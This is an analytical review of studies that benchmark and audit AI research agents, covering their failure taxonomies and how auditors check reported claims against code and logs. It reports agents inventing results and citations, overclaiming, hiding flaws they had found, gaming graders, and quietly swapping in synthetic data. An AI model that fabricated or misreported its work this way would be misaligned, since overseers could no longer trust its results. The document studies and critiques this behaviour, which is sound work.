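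Four agents attempted 30 such questions three times each: OpenHands with o4-mini, OpenHands with GPT-5, Codex with GPT-5, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4. A language model split each agent's conclusion into claims and compared them with the paper's claims. Claude Code did best, with an average F1 score of 46.7 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that were right with the share of the published findings it recovered.

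Wang and colleagues label claims instead of runs, so one run can contribute several labels. An error is either a wrong claim, which the original paper does not support, or a missed finding. For each error, a language model reads the full trajectory, the paper and the correct finding. It identifies the stage where the error first arose, chooses one of 16 error types and cites evidence from the log. The researchers check every label and discuss the ambiguous ones.

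A model therefore suggested the labels, and people approved them. This is quicker than reading thousands of lines of log, but a plausible justification may lead a reviewer to accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. The researchers also compared their automatic scoring with human judgement and found close agreement, but that comparison covered how the model splits conclusions into claims, not the accuracy of the stage labels.

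The four stages are research planning, implementation, experimental execution and conclusion formation. For each of the four agents, most errors were in planning or conclusion formation. The distribution of errors across stages looked broadly similar for all four, although Wang and colleagues stress that they did not test this statistically.

The definitions probably account for part of that majority. The main planning error, "method deviation", means that the agent used a different method from the original researchers, whose method it never saw. The labelling model's instructions are to look for a planning error first, and to use the analysis label only for agents that followed exactly the same steps as the paper and then misread the data. An agent that designed a sound alternative experiment but misread the results would therefore get a planning label.

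Similarly, a wrong claim appears to count as a conclusion error even if it came from a coding mistake much earlier. The instructions list all 16 error types in the scheme: 12 for missed findings, spread across the stages, and four for wrong claims. The four types for wrong claims describe how the claim relates to the published finding, not which step went wrong.

The four types for wrong claims do help with another objection, that agents might lose marks for valid discoveries that the original researchers missed.

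| Agent | Contradicts the finding | Unrelated to the question | Overgeneralised | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 42.0% | 47.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 66.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

At most about one wrong claim in nine was a plausible alternative, so the benchmark rarely seems to penalise real discoveries. Nearly half of the wrong claims from o4-mini, the weaker model, did not address the question, while the other agents mostly addressed it but got the wrong answer.

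One task shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to a stage. Agents had to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of certain races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes and then added back a single label, so that nothing else differed. Wang and colleagues report that every agent skipped the removal step in every run, and they use the task as their main example of method deviation. None of the four agents averaged more than 34.2 on the task, and two scored zero.

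Elsewhere, however, the paper reprints an agent's report on the same question to illustrate how claims are extracted. According to that report, the agent did remove the racial cues, but it got usable answers from only 182 of its 500 requests to GPT-3.5 because its program could not read the rest. If the report is accurate, the agent found the right design but lost most of its data to an implementation problem, which could explain why it saw no significant differences. The report could also be wrong, and the only way to find out is to check it against the log.

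The choice of papers also helps explain why planning was the main type of failure. Wang and colleagues selected experiments that could run within 24 hours on modest hardware without large-scale training, and most runs finished within an hour. They later added ten tasks from other fields, five of which involved analysing neural networks. OpenHands with GPT-5 exceeded a 60-minute time limit on three of those five. On the tasks that needed more computing power, the main failures were in implementation and execution rather than planning.

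### Percentages without a common total

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, used almost the same four stages but gave agents more of the answer. They built 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at two leading conferences in 2024. For each task, the agent received the research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the key scripts removed, and had 40 minutes. The researchers tested seven combinations of scaffold and model, with models including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The best combination succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, where success meant producing a complete and correct experiment that ran.

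A model judge, o3-mini, compared each agent's design, code and conclusion with the original, and a separate program ran the code in a clean environment. Each score came with a note on what had gone wrong. Kon and colleagues extracted 3,238 observations from these notes and grouped them into 361 failure types, adding a new type whenever none of the existing ones fitted. Their description of the method leaves open whether people or a model did the grouping. These are the most common types they list for each stage:

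| Stage | Failure type | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Incomplete or misclassified variables | 16.1% |
| Design | Irrelevant additions to the procedure | 7.6% |
| Implementation | Missing essential components | 39.7% |
| Implementation | Incomplete evaluation measure | 2.2% |
| Execution | Wrong environment or missing software | 29.4% |
| Execution | Errors in scripts or files | 23.8% |
| Conclusion | Missing content | 26.2% |
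| Conclusion | Incorrect interpretation | 19.7% |

Kon and colleagues conclude that the most prevalent problems arose in implementation. But these eight figures alone add up to about 165%, so they cannot be shares of a single total. The figures within each stage add up to less than 100%, so each may be a percentage of the failures in its own stage. In that case, they show that missing components were by far the most common implementation failure, but not that implementation failed more often than execution. If they are instead percentages of attempts, each of which could have several failures, comparing stages would be fairer.

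The execution figures also come from a smaller set of runs. Running the code took a long time, so the researchers ran it for 56 to 420 tasks per agent. They left out every run that had failed an earlier integrity check, for instance because the agent opened the original paper or used fake data.

The scores for each stage give a clearer comparison. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands met 16.0% of the design criteria and 35.0% of the implementation requirements. Its code ran in 33.2% of the tests, and its conclusions scored 13.4%. Design and conclusions were the weakest stages, as in *FIRE-Bench*. With o3-mini, the same scaffold scored 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation, 15.0% for execution and 21.0% for conclusions, so execution was the weakest stage by a small margin. A single ranking of stages for all agents would hide this difference. The o3-mini scores need some caution because o3-mini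 was also the judge.

Scores for separate stages can also overstate an agent's ability. Kon and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote plausible conclusions without a valid experiment, and that incorrect or mock code often ran without errors. They therefore also report combined scores. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code both ran and was correct for the task in 14.9% of cases, less than half the score for either property alone. With Amazon's Nova Pro in OpenHands, 26.8% of the code ran, but none of that code was correct.

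### Failures that do not fit a stage

A scheme with fixed stages works best when research proceeds in order and each mistake belongs to one step. Kon and colleagues noticed that agents in OpenHands often stopped early and gave a plausible answer without running the experiment, but none of the four stages in their scheme covers that decision. It would appear as missing code, missing setup files and a missing or unfounded conclusion, so a single choice to stop could add to the counts for three stages. A developer who read only the table might work on the agent's coding, when the first thing to change is its tendency to stop early.

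*FIRE-Bench* classes premature termination as an execution error, along with "laziness" (the agent tests only a few examples) and endless loops (the agent never finishes). A total for execution errors therefore includes both agents that do too little and agents that run endlessly.

Some failures start outside the agent's research. The labelling instructions for *FIRE-Bench* include a fifth group, system errors, which covers timeouts, missing access keys and failed calls to other models. This group doesn't fit neatly into the four stages, because a timeout could result from an overambitious plan, inefficient code or a slow outside service, which belong to different stages or to none.

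Neither set of stages has a category for invented results. *FIRE-Bench* assigns labels only where an agent's claim disagrees with the published paper, so an agent that remembered or guessed the right finding and made up the supporting numbers would receive no label. This is probably uncommon. Wang and colleagues inspected the trajectories and saw agents following the instructions to experiment. After accounting for difficulty, they also found that agents did no better overall on papers published before their models' training data ended. The integrity check in *EXP-Bench* rejects runs with fake data, but the table of failures does not show how common such runs were.

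Research also moves backwards, as when an agent runs an experiment, learns that the idea was poor and returns to planning. In Trehan and Chopra's project, an agent hit a time limit during execution and dropped the planner it was meant to test, which ruined the design. Under a rule that assigns an error to the stage where it first arose, this one could be labelled an execution error, because of the time limit, or a planning error, because the job was too large. Neither label would describe the damaging choice to drop the planner. Similarly, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied kept polishing papers whose central idea had failed, when they should have returned to an earlier stage. A list of stages has no entry for failing to go back.

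Both benchmarks also supply the research question, so neither study could have found failures in choosing one. Kon and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks also exclude finding gaps in the literature.

The categories that Kwa and colleagues used avoid some of these problems because they describe behaviour. But an agent can repeat a failed action while installing software, training a model or analysing data, and it can abandon a task at any point, so their 63 labels don't show which stage of research fails most. To find that out, someone would have to label each run again from the logs.

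## A taxonomy of 45 failure patterns applied to 800 runs

In August 2026, Fei and colleagues published AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs in which each failure is labeled with its root cause and the stage of research where it appeared. They sort the failures into the 45 patterns of the AutoResearch Failure Taxonomy (ARFT). They conclude that most failures occur because agents lack one ability, checking and revising their own work, and that this weakness lies in the models rather than the scaffolds. The counts are unusually detailed, but the experiment was not designed to separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds.

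### Tasks from seven sciences

Fei and colleagues began with 5,878 papers. A language model summarised what researchers in each field had believed before the paper and what remained unexplained. The agent receives these two summaries, but not the paper's method or conclusions, and must investigate the open question. The team dropped papers that needed purely laboratory work, relied on private data or addressed questions that took little more than a lookup to answer.

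The final 100 tasks span biology, chemistry, physics, materials science, medicine, geophysics and scientific computing. That range is much wider than machine learning, so the failure rates may not apply to an agent that improves image classifiers. Many of the tasks, however, involve training a predictive model.

Seventy tasks are open-ended. In one, the agent must determine whether ground temperature is a good substitute for air temperature in studies of cities, without feedback on its progress. The other 30 have a measurable target, such as accuracy in outlining brain tumours on scans.

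Some of the open-ended questions, such as how disturbed zinc signalling drives tumour growth, are hard to settle with a computer alone. An agent without a laboratory is likely to simulate the process, and a simulation can easily confirm the assumptions built into it. The tasks may therefore have been partly responsible when agents tested their ideas in circular ways.

Six models ran in Claude Code: Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5-mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. Each of the eight systems attempted every task once, with four hours per task. The agents had instructions to work in six stages: planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and a review of their own report.

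### How the runs got their labels

Experts read complete runs without a preset list of categories and wrote down every failure they saw. They grouped, split and merged these observations until further reading produced no new patterns. Three of them then labelled 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds. An appendix also lists free-form reports by the model judge as a source of the patterns, so it is unclear how many of the patterns came from people.

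The judge was Claude Opus 5, working as an agent in Claude Code. It could search each run's log, code, data and report, and rerun short calculations when a number looked suspicious. It wrote a long analysis of each run. In a second pass, a judge assigned each problem in the analysis to one of the 45 patterns, or to none. The labels mostly agreed with those of the human experts on the 50 runs.

The judge also had instructions to find 25 to 40 distinct problems per run. A program normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems or missed the minimum for any stage. The judge then had to try again and find at least five more. Runs that ended early had lower minimums.

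The result was 12,712 labels, or about 16 per run. Each pattern counts at most once per run, and only if the judge considered the failure established. The average of 16 is a poor measure of how flawed a typical run was, because the quota required a long list of problems even for a nearly perfect run. The quota probably also narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems, whose totals were 1,396 (Opus 4.8) and 1,818 (Qwen3.7-Max).

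### Where a failure appears and why

ARFT classifies each pattern on two axes, stage and root cause. The stage is where the failure appears. It is either one of the six stages in the agent's instructions or a separate group for failures that develop across several stages. The root cause is the kind of weakness behind the failure.

"Circular validation", for example, belongs to the experimental stage, and its root cause is a lack of scientific integrity. In one run, GLM-5.2 had to learn from noisy observations how a simplified model of the atmosphere behaves. It instead wrote the known equations into its program and achieved an error of exactly zero. "Shallow search" appears during the literature search and "superficial self-review" at the end, but the root cause of both is a lack of cognitive depth.

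| Root cause | What goes wrong | Example pattern and its stage | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and faithfulness | Claims do not match the code, data or sources | The code does not follow the stated method (experiments) | 3,944 | 31.0% |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | The agent searches or reviews superficially, or fails to change course | The literature search stops too soon (literature search) | 3,510 | 27.6% |
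| Scientific integrity and alignment | The agent takes shortcuts, overclaims or chases a metric | No result could refute the hypothesis (planning) | 4,256 | 33.5% |
| Engineering robustness | Programs crash, numbers overflow or files are unusable | The final files are broken or missing (several stages) | 1,002 | 7.9% |

The researchers assigned each pattern to exactly one root cause, so the shares depend on how they grouped the patterns. The shares also depend on the number of patterns under each cause, which is only seven for engineering and 12 or 13 for the others.

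Failures that make up a small share of the labels can also have a large effect on a run's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash did a largely sound study of chemical reactions but left out two pairs of brackets in its results file. The scoring program could not read the file, so the run scored zero.

### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

Six patterns appeared in more than two-thirds of the runs:

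| Pattern | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | Found a severe flaw in its own review but did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Overclaiming | Exaggerated its findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Method-conclusion disconnect | Drew a conclusion that its experiment did not support | 77.5% |
| Implementation discrepancy | Wrote code that did not carry out the method it described | 72.1% |
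| Circular validation | Tested its idea in a way that favoured success from the start | 69.0% |
| Metric misalignment | Measured something other than what the question required | 68.1% |

A run on forecasting the energy needed to heat and cool buildings illustrates the most common failure. The agent compared a simple model with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, hardly better than always predicting the average. In its review, the agent called this baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could easily have retrained the network or added a simple comparison, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

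Fei and colleagues file this run under a neighbouring pattern, "unremediated adversarial evidence", in which an agent acknowledges evidence against its conclusion and then ignores it. A judge would probably struggle to tell the two patterns apart, yet one counts as a lack of depth and the other as a lack of integrity. The misleading abstract could also count as overclaiming. A single decision can therefore add several labels under different root causes.

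Reward hacking is less common overall. It falls under "grader-fitting", which also includes leaked test data and cherry-picked results and appeared in 10.1% of runs. In one example, an agent had to learn the solutions of equations from training data. It noticed the exact solution in the task description and submitted that formula without opening the data. Most open-ended tasks give an agent little chance to do this. If all 81 cases came from the 240 runs on tasks with a target, the rate there would be about a third.

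### Invented evidence and other differences between systems

Each system had 100 runs, so these counts are also percentages:

| Pattern | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek | GLM | MiniMax | Qwen | GPT-5-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or untraceable sources | 17 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 23 | 25 | 61 | 37 |
| Invented methods or citations in the report | 14 | 27 | 39 | 22 | 42 | 44 | 66 | 58 |
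| Hallucinated results | 3 | 3 | 29 | 6 | 19 | 36 | 6 | 23 |
| Premature termination | 7 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 10 | 23 | 44 | 17 |
| Broken or missing final files | 8 | 15 | 23 | 32 | 13 | 54 | 38 | 18 |
| Uncorrected self-awareness | 84 | 82 | 87 | 84 | 84 | 92 | 87 | 60 |

Fei and colleagues found that agents differed most in how often they invented evidence. The clearest comparison is for hallucinated results. Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Max both ran in Claude Code on the same tasks, but Qwen invented results 12 times as often. Much of that gap very likely comes from the models themselves. Some could also come from how well each model suits Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models, though GLM-5.2, which is not an Anthropic model, invented results in only six runs there.

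Inventing sources and inventing results seem to be separate habits. GPT-5-mini often invented sources but rarely results, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro invented results more often than sources. Checking the kind of evidence an agent tends to invent may be more useful than simply telling it not to make things up.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rates of invented sources, and they were the only two models not run in Claude Code. Their scaffolds may have contributed, for instance by making web search easier or harder, but each of those scaffolds ran only one model, so its effect can't be separated from the model's.

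Engineering failures varied about as much as invention did. Qwen3.7-Max delivered broken or missing files in 54 runs. In one run, it wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and stopped after about a minute, apparently treating the task as a conversation. Only GPT-5-mini had a higher rate of premature termination. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to make later mistakes, so a low count for a late-stage failure is not always a good sign.

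Overclaiming varied much less between models, from 69 runs for GPT-5-mini to 88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8 overclaimed in 86 runs, although it had the fewest failure labels overall. Better models may invent less but still overclaim as often.

### The agent that improved a problem it had already won

Fei and colleagues describe one run in enough detail to follow the agent's decisions. The agent had to estimate hidden physical quantities, such as how easily fluid passes through a porous material, from measurements of their effects. The score on each of the task's six sub-problems was the agent's improvement over a reference method, and the overall score was the mean of the six.

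The names of the sub-problems are abbreviations from the agent's log. The one called 2ddf concerns flow through porous material, known as Darcy flow.

| Sub-problem | After attempt 4 | After attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1dkdv | +0.93 | +0.93 |
| 2dns | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2dtf | −2.38 | −2.38 |
| 2drdk | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2drddu | +0.38 | +0.79 |
| 2ddf (Darcy flow) | −12.1 | −12.1 |
| Mean | −2.03 | −1.96 |

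After attempt 4, the agent noted in its log that the Darcy problem was lowering the mean. It made one more focused attempt on the problem, then decided it had too little data to reduce the error further. It used its remaining budget on 2drddu, where it was already ahead of the reference.

The gain of 0.41 on 2drddu, divided across six problems, raised the mean by about 0.07. Raising the Darcy score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have raised the mean about as much. Earlier attempts had brought that score up from −56.5, so another improvement that small seems plausible. Leaving the Darcy problem alone was sensible if the agent was right about the data, but a single failed attempt was weak evidence that it was.

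The agent's diagnosis was partly wrong, though the researchers call it correct and fault only the response. The agent wrote in its log that it had beaten the reference on five of the six problems, but it had beaten it on only four. Besides neglecting a problem it had identified, it overlooked 2dtf, whose score never moved from −2.38 in seven attempts. Matching the reference there would have raised the mean by 0.40, nearly six times the gain the agent achieved.

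The researchers' label for the run, "baseline and ablation deficit", is also questionable. They define it as leaving out strong comparisons or failing to test which parts of a method matter. Two other patterns would fit better, failing to re-plan and adjusting minor details instead of looking for a better approach. The task also doesn't seem to match any of the 100 in the published list, and neither do those in several other case studies, such as the ones on argan oil and company sustainability ratings. The cases illustrate the patterns well, but some may not come from the runs that were counted.

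### One missing ability, or several

Fei and colleagues call the missing ability a "metacognitive loop". An agent with this ability would check its output against the evidence, revise what did not hold up and question whether its method was sound. They attribute grounding failures to not checking, depth failures to not acting on known flaws, and integrity failures to not questioning the method. Grounding, depth and integrity are the root causes of 92.1% of the labels.

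That figure is weaker support than it appears because the definition is so broad. Almost any mistake in a finished report is one the agent did not notice or did not fix, so the total would likely be large even if the mistakes had many unrelated causes.

The counts for individual systems suggest that finding flaws and fixing them are separate abilities. Opus 4.8 reviewed its own work superficially in 18 runs and GPT-5-mini in 60, so Opus was much better at looking for flaws. Yet they left severe flaws uncorrected in almost the same number of runs, 84 and 87. Gemini 3.5 Flash left severe flaws uncorrected in the fewest runs, 60, but it also reviewed superficially in 54, so it may have left fewer flaws uncorrected because it found fewer.

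### The model or the scaffold

The researchers attribute the weakness to the models because the same patterns recur in all eight systems. They write that running one model in several scaffolds helps separate the model's influence from the scaffold's, but no model in their list of systems ran in more than one. Six of the eight systems used Claude Code, and all eight worked through the same six stages and had the same kind of judge. A failure that is equally common across the models may well come from these shared parts. Hallucinated results are better evidence of a weakness in particular models because their frequency varied widely between models in the same scaffold.

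The setup of AutoResearchEval also encouraged its most common failure. After finishing the report, the agent had to reread it as a sceptical reviewer and add a review at the end naming the report's weakest point. The instructions told the agent to write an honestly hedged conclusion in the results file if the evidence was weak, but they did not include a step for revising the report after the review. The judge was explicitly told to count a flaw that the agent named but did not correct as a problem. An agent that followed the review step exactly, found a serious flaw and stopped would probably get the label for this failure.

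The 82.5% rate therefore comes from agents that were required to criticise their work but not to change it, so it does not show that they were unable to revise. The result is still worrying, because they were free to revise and a careful researcher would have done so without being told.

Fei and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a scaffold could refuse a report until the agent fixes the result or withdraws the claim, but say they did not test this. They are more doubtful that a scaffold could fix failures such as never considering a second hypothesis, because it would have nothing to compare with the first. They group 62% of the depth labels under judging results, which they think a scaffold could repair, and 27% under recognising the limits of what the agent knows.

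*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for attributing failures to the models. The researchers ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. A model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs the researchers analysed for behaviour.

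But the two scaffolds were very similar. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and commands as ordinary text, and in the other it issued commands in a structured format. Neither made the agent check or revise anything, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about scaffolds that do. The 68% comes from only one of the two scaffolds.

### When something outside the agent requires a check

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) reports a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted eight machine learning tasks under three setups. When prompted to criticise its own work, the model claimed success on all eight without evidence. Chen counted two unsupported claims when the system checked for a finished run and the required files before accepting a claim, and none when it also checked the criteria for success before the work began.

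This result is narrow because a file can exist and still contain bad science, and the versions with checks also allowed retries. Keeping records was optional in the first version, so some of its eight failures may reflect missing records. Still, the same model made fewer unsupported claims once the system around it required evidence, which suggests that a better model is not the only way to reduce them.

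*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) comes closer to including the missing revision step. A research agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol wrote five papers, mostly about environmental questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study and reviewed the draft, and the research agent then had two hours to respond. It fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11.

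One draft reported that satellite image data helped to match similar wetlands, but the agent's control tests had produced changes just as large with shuffled data. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying the claim in that case, but had not applied it. This looks very much like the most common failure in AutoResearchEval, except that here the agent withdrew the claim after another model pointed out the problem in review and the process required an answer.

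There were only five runs and no comparison group without a reviewer. Two AI models other than Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the final versions, but they saw only the papers, not the code or data. Claude Opus 5.5 was also newer than the models in AutoResearchEval. The results show that an agent can revise its conclusions when pressed, but not how much of the improvement came from the reviewer rather than from having to respond.

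Other evidence suggests that requiring a check is not always enough. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents that carried out computer tasks in the same scaffold. They checked their work in more than 99% of cases, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only about half the time. The repair rate ranged from 24% for the weakest model to 76% for the strongest. Because the scaffold was the same, this range suggests that the models themselves differ in how well they repair errors.

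Finding something new may depend even more on the model. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended discovery, a scaffold that told agents to try to disprove their ideas reduced the number of runs with no experiment requests from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. The number of discoveries rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Asking for self-criticism did not clearly help either. The agents ran the tests they were asked for but did not learn much more from them, much as Fei and colleagues would expect of agents that do not think of better hypotheses.

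The most likely explanation is that both the scaffold and the model contribute. A scaffold can probably prevent some unsupported claims and make an agent respond to a flaw, while the quality of the repair and the range of ideas depend more on the model. Measuring how much each contributes would require running the same models on AutoResearchEval's tasks with different requirements for checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists four points at which a scaffold can intervene: instructions at the start, reminders during the work, required checks when the agent tries to finish, and review by a separate critic before the system accepts the result. AutoResearchEval used only instructions at the start.

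## Checks of what agents reported against what they ran

Suppose three agents each report that their image classifier reached 91% accuracy. The first never finished a training run and made the number up. The second copied the test answers into its program. The third trained a real model but, because of a mistake in its script, tested it on images from the training set. The three reports could be identical, and anyone who trusted the scores would count all three runs as successes. A researcher who read only failed runs, as Kwa and colleagues did for their 63 labels, would not read any of these.

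Auditors look for such failures by comparing a report's claims with the code, logs and data behind them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides the work into three jobs: checking the code that computes a result, whether the reported result follows from that code, and the data the analysis started from. Rerunning the code would expose the first agent, because nothing in its folder produces 91%. The other two would pass, since their programs do output 91%, and an auditor would have to read the code to find out why.

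### Why the evidence is easy to miss

Some automatic checks test only a program's exit code, which indicates success if the program finishes without crashing. *Beyond Execution* (2026) tested an auditing system on 30 tasks in which agents reproduced earlier research, and found five kinds of failure that such a check cannot detect. The most common were incomplete execution (53.3%) and "silent protocol degradation" (20.0%), in which the experiment departs from the specified procedure without producing an error message.

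An auditor who only skims a run's log may miss reward hacking. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a collection of 169 machine learning research runs by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, built to test ways of detecting it. The median run had 264 commands, only one of them hacked. An auditor who read 20 of those commands at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing the hacked one.

Rerunning the work is more reliable when the scoring method allows it. *ScientistOne* (2026) audits 15 papers from each of five automated research systems. One was Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2, which takes a project from idea to finished paper. Its reported scores matched the rerun in 5 of 12 papers, and its code matched the described method in 5 of 15. The auditors were also promoting their own system, whose scores matched in all 12 papers, but people checked the flagged scores by hand.

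Some claims cannot be checked because the records are missing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a claim had an unresolved mismatch with the sources, code or experiments cited for it. The rate for the paper's own system, XCIENTIST, was between 3.6% and 16.7%, lower than for three other systems. But the rate included unverifiable claims as well as confirmed mismatches, and most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from having fewer unverifiable claims. XCIENTIST clearly kept better records, but it did not necessarily make fewer false claims.

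### Invented results in MLR-Bench

*MLR-Bench* has 201 tasks drawn from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences, but it ran experiments on only ten of them, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

A model judge that could read the code and execution logs found these cases. Human reviewers focused on the papers and found fewer. They noticed numbers that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should be close to 0.5. They would probably have missed a plausible invented score, such as 0.51.

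The researchers also looked for four types of hallucination in papers that two systems wrote on the same ten tasks. The AI Scientist v2 ran on o4-mini. MLR-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, used o4-mini for ideas and writing and Claude Code for experiments. The researchers chose types they could check against facts, and left out weaker reasoning problems such as a conclusion that does not follow from the method.

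| Type | What it covers | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Faked experimental results | Data or outcomes that the agent made up, or experiments it never performed | More than half of the tasks for both systems, and nearly all for The AI Scientist v2 |
| Hallucinated methodology | A technique that the paper describes but the code does not contain | More than half of the tasks for both systems, and nearly all for The AI Scientist v2 |
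| Incorrect citations | References that are wrong or that nobody can find | Half of MLR-Agent's tasks, and fewer for The AI Scientist v2 |
| Mathematical errors | Wrong equations, flawed derivations or misapplied concepts | Rarely |

Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searched each paper and listed their evidence for each type, which human annotators then checked. This saves a lot of reading and should remove most false accusations. But the annotators started from what the judges had flagged, so they probably didn't find inventions that both judges missed, and the counts are best read as minimums.

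The two judges disagreed sharply when they graded the two systems, so using both was sensible. On a ten-point scale for soundness, Gemini gave The AI Scientist v2 an average of 5.0 and MLR-Agent 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have been lenient toward work by the same model, but the sample is too small to tell.

The 80% rate also comes from one older model on ten tasks. Fei and colleagues tested newer models on different tasks and found hallucinated results in 3% to 36% of runs, depending on the system.

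### How a failed experiment becomes a number

*MLR-Bench* used execution logs to trace where the invented results came from. The trouble often began with an ordinary technical failure, such as a crash or missing software. The agent then wrote code that generated plausible results and used them to complete the work, rather than reporting the failure or stopping. It did so even though its instructions banned fake data.

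Programmers routinely use placeholder numbers, such as random values to check that a chart draws correctly while the real experiment is still running. These placeholders become invented results if the agent never replaces them and the report doesn't mention them. MLR-Agent's design may make this easier, because one model runs the experiments and another writes the paper from a report, figures and a log of commands. If the report presents placeholders as findings, the second model has to discover the substitution in the log.

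The same thing can happen when an experiment is slow, even if nothing crashes. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a run in which the Agent Laboratory system replaced the supplied data with an artificial dataset. The system gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log, but did not disclose the change in its final paper.

The original mistake may come even earlier, in the choice of idea. *MLR-Bench* suggests that some ideas were impractical from the start and that the agents had no way to check this before they began. The machine had four graphics cards, too few for many experiments on large models. In such a case, a better plan might have prevented the invented number in the report.

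### Four pitfalls in two systems

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four failures that can make honest-looking results misleading. They created a new task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

The first failure was choosing easy benchmarks. The researchers prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, disguised their names and asked each system to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous scores, and 18.0% when it could not. A high previous score marked a dataset as easy, so the system may have been using those scores to choose.

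To test for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would mean the system had seen the flipped labels or had tested its model on other data. The researchers found no sign of leakage in 20 runs of each system. However, The AI Scientist v2 used a reduced or artificial dataset in five runs and got a perfect score in three of them.

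Agent Laboratory made a similar substitution in two runs. One scored 71.0% against a ceiling of 70%, just high enough to attract attention. The other, the run with the artificial dataset, scored 66.0%, so neither a reader of the paper nor a search for suspiciously high scores would have flagged it.

The third test checked for metric misuse, which means reporting whichever measure looks best. The researchers offered two equally valid measures and corrupted the data so that one came out lower. Neither system consistently chose the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure was listed first. With one measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and with the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

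The most serious finding was post-hoc selection bias, which means trying several methods and choosing what to report based on their test scores. The researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

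The scaffold causes this bias by giving test scores to the step that picks the winning candidate. Every number in the finished paper may come from a real run, and rerunning the winning code would reproduce it. An auditor therefore needs the record of the rejected candidates to detect the bias.

### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 examples, half of which contained it. The judge saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

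| Measure | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across all four failures | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Share of failures found | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Share of sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy on data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With only the paper, the judge did about as well as chance. When it also saw the code, it improved most at detecting data leakage, probably because the code shows directly which data the model trained on. But leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real runs, so the researchers inserted examples by hand, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

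False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside this test. If 100 of 1,000 projects contained a failure, then at the rates in the table the judge would find 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. Only about 22% of its flags would be correct. With access to logs and code, an automatic audit is useful for deciding what a person should read, but its flags are not reliable enough to count as failures.

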